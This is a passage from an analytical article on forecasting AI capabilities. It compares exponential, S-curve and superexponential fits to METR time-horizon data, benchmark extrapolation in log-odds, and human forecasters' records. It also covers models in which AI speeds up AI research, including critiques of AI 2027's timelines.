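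The inflection points in the base-and-reasoning model rest on even less data. At most seven of the 15 AI models had reasoning training, and the newest of these seven came out more than six months before the reasoning curve's inflection point. The last model that clearly lacked such training was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month before the inflection point for base ability. After that, METR's data show base ability only in combination with reasoning, so the split between the two depends on the curves the modellers assumed.

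Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they say continued exponential growth is also plausible. Their later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract relies on the same inflection point and adds a call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

### How the forecasts did

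A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the single S-curve's ceiling is about twice the horizon around June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, lists horizons on METR's original tasks of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 in July. Interpolating between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes in early June, and therefore a ceiling of just under three and a half hours. In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR published a higher estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the paper's 15 models.

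The same calculation on METR's revised tasks puts the ceiling at just over five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The bottom of its 95% interval was 5.3 hours, almost exactly at the ceiling, so the single S-curve became very unlikely but was not quite excluded. In September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours excluded it.

The base-and-reasoning model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026. METR's seven-month doubling trend implied a time horizon of about three hours in February and five in early July. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, five months before the two forecasts were expected to diverge, both were about two doublings too low.

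Under the base-and-reasoning model, the horizon can double only about once more after June 2026, because by then reasoning has delivered half of its gain and base ability has nearly levelled off. That implies a ceiling of about 10 hours, or perhaps 16 on the revised tasks. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 1.3 to 2 doublings above that ceiling. METR's trend of doubling every seven months was even further off.

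These measurements rule out both of the paper's S-curves as fitted, but they are weaker evidence on whether growth has started to slow. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled about every four months, compared with every 3.2 months in the year before. That could be an early sign of levelling off or just noise. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the later doubling time was 2.4 months and growth had sped up. If it was 66 hours, the horizon has since shrunk. Faisal reports that METR's doubling time for recent frontier models is 3.6 months, which is better evidence than a comparison of any two models and shows no levelling off so far.

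The data are more useful for ruling out low ceilings. On a logistic curve, when the horizon reaches a given fraction of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by that same fraction. If a forecaster can show that growth has slowed by less than a quarter at a horizon of 40 hours, the ceiling must be above 160 hours. Ruling out a ceiling of 1,000 hours in the same way would require detecting a slowdown as small as 4%.

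### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

At a time horizon of 16 hours, a ceiling of 1,000 hours lowers the growth rate by 1.6%, which would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months by about two days. A ceiling of 10,000 hours lowers the growth rate by 0.16%, which would lengthen the doubling time by about four hours. Both effects are much smaller than the gap between METR's estimates of the recent doubling time from models since 2023 and since 2024, which differ by more than a month.

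The table shows how long the difference would stay hidden. It starts from 40 hours in September 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months in the absence of a ceiling:

| Date | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| March 2027 | 127 | 126 | 117 |
| September 2027 | 403 | 389 | 296 |
| March 2028 | 1,280 | 1,140 | 570 |
| September 2028 | 4,060 | 2,900 | 810 |

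A 1,000-hour ceiling lowers the time horizon by only 0.4 doublings after one year, and a 10,000-hour ceiling lowers it by 0.5 doublings after two years. Both effects would be hard to detect, since METR's alternative analyses of Claude Opus 4.6 differed by 1.2 doublings.

Fitting the ceiling to the data doesn't solve this problem, because small measurement errors produce large errors in the fitted ceiling. Three exact measurements are enough to determine an S-curve. Suppose the true ceiling is 1,000 hours and three equally spaced measurements should be 10, 38.8 and 139 hours. If the middle one is 5% too high, the fitted ceiling is about 500 hours. If it is 3% too low, the fitted ceiling is about 3,900 hours. If it is 5% too low, the three points curve upwards too strongly for any S-curve, and the fit has no ceiling.

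Constance Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard* (2020) uses an animation to show how hard it is to predict where an S-curve will level off. Crozier picked an S-curve at random, generated points from it with random errors, and refitted the curve as each point arrived. The fits were very poor during the exponential phase and still wrong in the nearly straight middle section, with more than 40 points available. They settled on the right curve only once the data began to level off. This was an easy case because the points came from an S-curve. METR's trend had far fewer points, and nobody knows whether the underlying process follows an S-curve.

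METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve: small differences in early data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The objection applies to the base-and-reasoning model, whose reasoning data all come from before the inflection point. The single S-curve, whose inflection point was inside the data, had a different problem. The latest models seemed to follow a straight line, which turned out to be a short stretch of a steeper curve.

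*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian re-analysis of METR's revised data, compared four curves for how models' underlying ability changes over time. Ability is roughly proportional to the logarithm of a model's horizon, so a straight line gives an exponential horizon, a quadratic gives a superexponential one, a power law can be slower or faster than exponential, and an S-curve levels off. The four did about equally well in an approximate test on held-out results, but their forecasts differed widely. The mean date for a one-month horizon was September 2028 with the straight line, January 2028 with the power law and November 2027 with the quadratic, while the S-curve almost never reached a one-month horizon.

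Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of the alternatives probably wouldn't fit the older models well. When the analyst added those models, the four shapes still scored about equally, although they all fit the change of pace around 2024 poorly. The power-law fit favoured acceleration over slowing, so the data didn't support an S-curve, though they couldn't exclude one.

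Measured progress could also level off because of the test. If a forecaster had fitted an S-curve only to results from METR's old task suite, the curve's ceiling might have reflected the suite's shortage of long tasks.

### When growth will level off

Growth in the time horizon can't continue forever, and sceptics often conclude that forecasts of very capable AI are unrealistic. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes that conclusion in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that this may not happen when someone analyses it, and that the curve can pass any particular level of capability first.

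Alexander gives several examples of forecasters who expected a trend to level off too soon. UN demographers kept projecting that falling birth rates in some countries would soon level off, but the rates kept falling. Forecasts in the World Energy Outlook repeatedly showed solar installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. Alexander ranks the Ge paper first because the next model after its analysis was far above its curve.

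These examples show that the mistake is common, but Alexander chose them to make that point, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often growth continues. The opposite mistake is also common. For example, extending the early growth in COVID-19 deaths or von Foerster's population curve eventually gave figures that were far too high.

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander proposes a default called Lindy's law, under which a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted a years has a probability of

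a / (a + s)

of lasting at least s more. Counting from 2019, AI progress had lasted seven years, so it had a 50% chance of lasting another seven and a 22% chance of ending within two.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the trend. If the current trend began when growth sped up in about 2024, it is about two years old and, by Lindy's law, has a 50% chance of ending within another two. Lindy's law can't be used to determine which starting date is right, or whether the trend will end in a plateau, a slower exponential or another acceleration.

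Sceptics have a better argument when they know something about the process, such as how many people an epidemic can infect. Crozier gives the example of smartphone ownership, which grows more slowly as fewer people are left without one. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best way to forecast it. A good engineer could have calculated the top speed of a type of jet engine without waiting for the speed record to level off.

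The known constraints on AI, such as the supply of chips, mostly point to slower growth, not to a ceiling on the time horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong essay, predicted that the limits of reinforcement learning would slow growth from about tenfold a year towards the earlier rate of threefold. For years, such a slowdown can hold the horizon down as much as a ceiling would. If growth had dropped to threefold a year immediately after GPT-6 Astra, the horizon would reach 360 hours in September 2028, less than half the 810 hours in the table for a 1,000-hour ceiling, but it would still pass 1,000 hours in 2029. A forecaster who sees growth weaken in 2027 will therefore need to know why before concluding that a plateau is near.

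### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

New methods can keep an overall trend growing while each method levels off. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Each improved quickly until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

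Ge and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. For k technologies whose S-curves multiply, they analyse the formula

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and α is the gap between one inflection point and the next. Before any inflection point, all k factors grow exponentially at a rate of 1, so their product grows at a rate of k. Each time a factor passes its inflection point and levels off, the total rate drops by about 1. With five technologies, it falls from 5 to 4, then 3, 2, 1 and finally 0.

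This formula doesn't describe METR's data well. Its doubling times lengthen from the first inflection point onwards, while METR found that they shortened in about 2024. The mismatch arises because every technology in the formula contributes exponential growth from the beginning, even before anyone has invented it. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data is more realistic because its factor 1 + γ₂r stays at 1 until reasoning training begins, then climbs to a higher level, which allows a new method to speed up growth.

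A made-up example shows how successive training methods can produce a steady trend. Suppose each new method eventually multiplies the time horizon by 32 (five doublings), and a new method starts to take effect every 18 months. The horizon then doubles every 3.6 months on average. If each method's gains spread over more than 18 months, the gains overlap and the trend looks smooth, although no single method could sustain it.

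Now suppose that the latest method is halfway through its five doublings when the horizon is 40 hours, and that no other method follows. The remaining two and a half doublings take the horizon to about 226 hours, where it stays. Growth up to 40 hours would look the same whether or not a successor was coming. The milestone in METR's original forecast, month-long tasks of 167 hours, is below the plateau, so AI could still reach it even if progress follows an S-curve.

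Extrapolating METR's exponential trend assumes that developers will keep finding new methods, as Ge and colleagues point out. They argue that exponential growth will end if breakthroughs stop, and they leave it to specialists to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. Past breakthroughs are some evidence that more will come, but the time-horizon data contain only one clear change of method, the arrival of reasoning, which is too few to estimate reliably how often such changes happen.

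The argument also needs a rule for what counts as a breakthrough. Developers constantly improve their training data, algorithms and model designs, and Ge and colleagues say they lack the information to model these separately. Many small improvements could sustain growth without any single one being as large as reasoning. If the horizon keeps doubling, a defender of the S-curve can always credit a new method after the fact. The base-and-reasoning model avoided this problem because it predicted a specific date for the slowdown in reasoning, June 2026, which others could check within months.

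## Benchmark forecasts by extrapolation and by people

The shape of the curve is easier to choose for benchmark scores than for the time horizon, because a percentage score cannot exceed 100%, while nobody knows where the time horizon will level off. Forecasters still have to estimate how fast scores will rise, and on AI benchmarks they have usually underestimated the pace.

### Percentages and log-odds

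In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, fitted exponentials to scores on four benchmarks and wrote that AI was improving exponentially. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that such curves soon give impossible scores above 100%. On GDPval, which compares AI's work with that of human experts, Mollick's curve was at 87% on March 5 and doubled every 237 days, so it would pass 100% around April 21.

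A score has to flatten when a model has few questions left to get right, even if the model's ability keeps rising at the same pace. The post therefore goes too far when it treats the flattening of these scores as evidence that AI progress is slowing.

Forecasters avoid impossible scores by fitting a logistic curve in time. If p is the score as a fraction and t is time, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

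The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If the score follows a logistic curve, its log-odds follow a straight line, so a forecaster can fit a line, extend it and convert the result back to a percentage.

Equal steps in log-odds look very unequal in percentage points:

| Change in score | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.20 |
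| 10% to 20% | 0.81 |
| 50% to 67% | 0.71 |
| 96% to 98% | 0.71 |

A model that scores 2% gets 2 questions right for every 98 it gets wrong. Moving to 4% slightly more than doubles that ratio, and so does moving from 10% to 20%. Moving from 10% to 12% raises it by less than a quarter. If a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who thinks in percentage points expects 6% after one more year and 12% after four. The straight line in log-odds gives 8%, 15%, 26% and 42% over the same four years.

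In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) gives this mistake as one reason his forecasts from 2025 were too low.

Some benchmark scores need to be corrected before extrapolation. Guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. For one of its indexes, Epoch AI subtracts the guessing rate from the score, then divides the result by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and no answer-key errors, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

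### One scale for many benchmarks

A line fitted to one benchmark is useful only while models score well above zero and well below the ceiling. The method behind the ECI combines benchmarks of different difficulty into a longer series. Ho and colleagues use the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models with results on several benchmarks link the scales together. They set the difficulty of one language test, WinoGrande, to zero. Dates played no part in the fit, so the straight line that capability follows over time comes from the data.

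That line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On a made-up benchmark with D = 3 and α = 3, GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, would score 26%. A model one year behind it on the trend would score 6%, and models one and two years ahead would score 65% and 90%.

Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be 168-hour weeks rather than 40-hour working weeks, because their conversion formula gives about 2,800 hours for a capability of 4.5, which would be 70 working weeks. Extrapolating from GPT-6 Astra at METR's recent doubling time gives somewhat more than 4,000 hours at about the same date. The two forecasts agree to within about one doubling, but Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion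 formula to models with horizons of a few hours at most.

They also ran a backtest from September 2024, just as the first reasoning models appeared. A line fitted to data from 2023 onwards slightly underestimated the following year's progress. When they included the sparse data from 2019 to 2022, the slope fell to 0.42 units a year and the underestimate grew. The longer series also lowers the three-year forecast from about 4.5 units to 3.8. By their formula, the choice of start date alone changes the forecast time horizon thirteenfold.

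Later results allow a rough check of these slopes. Epoch AI's published index uses the same method on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper, these models are 0.84 or 0.68 units apart, depending on the version of Sonnet, so 0.55 units is about 13 to 16 index points. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, a slope of 0.55 units a year implies a score of 164 to 168 in September 2026, and a slope of 0.42 implies 161 to 163. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. This favours the 0.55 slope, which came from the shorter series, although a leading model's score is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

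### Which curve predicts best

Ho and colleagues also searched their series for a change of slope and found one in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In tests on simulated data, the search detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. When the data contained no acceleration, however, it still reported one 38% of the time on average.

In April 2026, Epoch AI used a better test, comparing how well different curves predict results they weren't fitted to. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola.

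Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation, a series of backtests. It fitted each curve to the earliest part of the data, measured its errors on later results, added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process. Before comparing the curves, it chose errors over the next six months as the main score.

The acceleration around the time of the first reasoning models was clear on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The best curve overall was a pair of straight lines, one for models with reasoning training and one for models without it. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Recent training hasn't targeted that benchmark's conditions, which allow models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. But WeirdML V2 includes only about a year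 of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

The three positive results overlap, because some of the mathematics benchmarks also feed into the ECI. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, because the candidates were chosen in 2026. Nobody in early 2024 would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, which didn't exist yet, and cross-validation can't remove this advantage. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular curve, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

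### The forecasting contest of 2021

Human forecasters can use information that isn't in the trend, such as news of a promising training method. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest to find out how well they do. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes by predicting what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

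*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the start was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, a rise of 0.67 in log-odds, but the result was 50.3%, a rise of 2.6. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Their forecasts were slightly too low on a video benchmark and too high on one that measures how well image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation.

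Extra money and experience didn't make forecasts much more accurate. Steinhardt paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, but the score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

The forecast error on MATH depended heavily on the date. Google published its Minerva model's 50.3% result on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. Record scores move in jumps, so a forecast for a particular day can be wrong by a whole jump even if its longer trend is right.

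The forecasters had too few results on MATH to fit a trend line instead. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that only two sets existed when they made their predictions, from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The commenter suggested looking at how scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly the jump that followed on MATH. This is one example chosen in hindsight, but it would have justified a much wider forecast range.

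Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year and evaluated them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He had used overall trends, but had also estimated the separate gains from larger models, more mathematical training data and better prompting. A straight line in log-odds through the two record MATH scores would have predicted 95%. Judgement beat extrapolation here because extending the line meant assuming that the jump from Minerva was the normal rate of progress.

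Steinhardt ranked himself and the public forecasting site Metaculus about equal at the top. He placed AI experts in another tournament next, followed by superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, and then Hypermind's forecasters.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the 169 experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave low probabilities to what happened on four measures of AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave the outcomes a 9.7% chance and AI experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but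 it cost $7.50. So a general tendency to expect little change doesn't explain their errors on AI.

### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, drew 421 forecasters around the end of 2024. Most were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the scores, and the last column converts the errors into log-odds:

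| Benchmark | Score at time of survey | Median forecast | Result | Forecast error (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |

On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that isn't scored in percent, survey respondents expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They did much better than forecasters had in 2021, though their accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and Epoch AI found that forecasts made before the announcement were too low and those made after it were somewhat too high.

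The forecasters' uncertainty ranges were also reasonable. Across the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of their 80% intervals contained the result. But all the intervals for a given benchmark were tested against the same result, so this is weaker evidence of good calibration than it would be over many separate questions.

Survey respondents did worst on revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion, 0.9 doublings higher. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and many seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold from about $6.4 billion, so a forecast of tripling from the correct starting figure would still have been too low, at $19 billion.

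Some people who expected especially fast progress did well. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-takeoff scenario AI 2027, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress.

### The LEAP panel and Todd's scoring

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff of leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In October 2026, Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared many of its forecasts and his own with the outcomes.

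On FrontierMath, the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected at least 90%. The median member of the public expected 50%. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd's 2026 forecast was too low by 3.5 in log-odds, and the score reached 94% more than three years earlier than his forecasts implied.

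After these forecasts were made, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Scores rose for all models, and Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Part of the forecasters' error therefore comes from predicting results on the old version, where flawed problems limited the maximum score. The correction doesn't explain the error in Todd's forecast, because scores on the old version had already passed it a year early.

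Some forecasters did expect such progress. In July 2025, traders in the play-money market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave a 57% chance that AI would reach 80% by the end of 2026.

On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The survey closed on December 20, 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast five years early. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%, compared with his forecast of 23% for the end of 2026.

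These percentages are imprecise. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The previous leaders had solved one each. Solving a second problem would have raised their log-odds by 0.77, nearly as much as going from 10% to 20%. The direction of the error is clear, but its size could easily change with a different set of problems.

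The panel had much better information about the time horizon. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, it forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best horizon at the start was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

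The experts' longer forecast was even more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that they gave an even chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of at least two and a half years. No published estimate of the trend is anywhere near that slow, so the median expert must have expected growth to slow sharply or made the two forecasts without comparing them.

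Revenue was again higher than people expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 predicted an annualised revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, 0.8 doublings higher. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

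Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to score. They all cover the same 18 months of rapid progress, so many of the misses share one cause and shouldn't count as separate evidence that forecasters are biased.

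### A famous open problem

People made their largest error on mathematics research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

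The LEAP experts were closer but disagreed widely. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas.

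A trend line would not have given a date for this event, because before 2026 there was no series of solved open problems to extend. FrontierMath scores were only evidence that AI was getting better at difficult mathematics, and a forecaster still had to judge how high a model would need to score before it could make discoveries. An accurate benchmark forecast would have been a reason to move the date much earlier than 2054, but it couldn't have established what score was high enough.

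### Would a trend line have done better?

Researchers have long suspected that simple extrapolation forecasts at least as well as people do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, and there was no good evidence that even the median of their forecasts beat it. But that comparison covered 38 questions on several subjects, many about quantities that change slowly, whereas AI benchmark scores have changed quickly.

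For 2026, the answer depends on which trend the forecaster extends. The table compares a slower and a faster trend for three of the questions:

| Question | People's forecast | Slower trend | Faster trend | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, September 2026 | 32% (Todd, for December) | 55% | 89% | 94% |
| 80% time horizon, December 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.4 hours | 5.8 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
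| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, December 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $91 billion | $146 billion | $100 billion by July |

Both FrontierMath trends are straight lines in log-odds that pass through the 40.7% score at the end of 2025. The faster one starts from 2% in November 2024, and the slower one from o3's 24% a month later. Starting one month later changes the forecast by 34 percentage points. The comparison with Todd is unfair because he made his forecast four months before the 40.7% score, which both lines use. A line through only the first two scores would have predicted 99% by early 2025, while respondents to the AI Digest survey were almost exactly right about the end of that year.

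For the time horizon, the slower trend doubles every seven months, as in METR's original estimate, and the faster one every 4.3 months, METR's figure for models since 2023. Both start from 1.5 hours in April 2026 and assume that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon. The experts' median matches the slower trend's forecast, though they may not have calculated it that way. A trend line would have been more accurate than their median only if it had been fitted to more recent models. METR's rate for models since 2024, a doubling every 2.9 months, gives a forecast of 11 hours.

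The two revenue trends start from $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, including xAI, and grow threefold and 4.8-fold a year. Superforecasters' forecast matched the slower trend. Revenue has since grown faster than both, so extending the 2025 growth rate would also have given too low a forecast, though a closer one than the superforecasters'.

Todd gives the same explanation for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or growth would return to its earlier rate, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. That was reasonable given the evidence he had. Extrapolating a recent trend can overshoot badly when the trend rests on a single jump, as the MATH forecast for 2023 did.

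A forecaster can reduce this risk by taking the growth rate from an index of many benchmarks, where one model's leap on one test has little effect. Backtests can help choose the start date, but only after enough results have come in. In September 2024, the data from 2023 onwards gave a better forecast than the longer series, but it was still too low because the models that would raise the slope had just begun to appear.

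## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Extending a benchmark trend assumes that whatever drives it will continue at the same pace, which won't hold if AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves them. Better AI then adds research labour, which produces better AI sooner. Models of this feedback loop can give much earlier dates for very capable AI than a straight line does, but the dates depend on quantities that are hard to measure.

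### The research feedback equation

These models track software efficiency, S, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If S doubles, the developer can train an equally good model with half the compute. Thomas Kwa uses a standard form of the equation in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026):

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

R is research effort, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing by S gives the growth rate:

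g = R × S^(−β)

With β = 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29% every time S doubles, unless research effort rises by 41%. Companies have so far kept up by hiring people and buying more chips for experiments.

Now hold staff and compute fixed, and suppose that better AI raises research effort in proportion to S^λ. The growth rate is then proportional to

S^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, meaning that each gain in efficiency adds more to research effort than to the difficulty of the next gain. Growth is then hyperbolic, as in von Foerster's population formula, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ exceeds β by 0.15, for example, each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows, though it may stay fast for years.

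The condition applies when compute is fixed. If a company keeps buying chips, that also raises R, and progress can speed up even when λ is below β. An observed acceleration therefore doesn't establish that the loop could sustain itself.

λ depends on how much labour better AI provides and how much that labour helps when experiments also need chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling S lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. If research effort rises with the square root of labour, then λ = 0.5, and the loop accelerates only if β is below 0.5. If the new AIs are also better researchers, λ is higher.

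### AI 2027's shrinking doublings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and their median dates were somewhat later.

One of the models behind the scenario extended METR's time horizon to the point where AI would code better than the best people. Eli Lifland, who led the timelines work, put a 45% probability on superexponential growth even without help from AI researchers. In those simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4 months, the next two take 3.6 and 3.24, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

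4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in August 2028, however short it was at the start. The table shows how long it takes to reach a working month of 167 hours from three starting points:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant 4-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 38 months | 25 months |
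| 15 seconds | 15.3 | 61 months | 32 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 25.3 | 101 months | 37 months |

A starting horizon 60,000 times shorter delays the result by more than five years if growth is exponential, but by only one year if it is superexponential. The capability of current models, which is the best-measured input, therefore hardly affects the superexponential forecast.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, criticised the AI 2027 team for choosing by hand both the shape of their curve and the 10% by which each doubling of AI's time horizon is shorter than the last. The curve also fitted past data poorly. Projecting the 10% rule backwards from a four-month doubling in early 2025 dates GPT-2's two-second horizon to about March 2018, nearly a year before GPT-2 came out. The simulation made the mismatch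 worse by also multiplying the pace of research by a factor that grew exponentially as AI improved. This factor keeps shrinking as the simulation is run backwards, so research in earlier years appears far slower than it was. One commenter suggested adding AI's contribution to a steady human one, so that the human part would remain when the AI part shrank to nothing.

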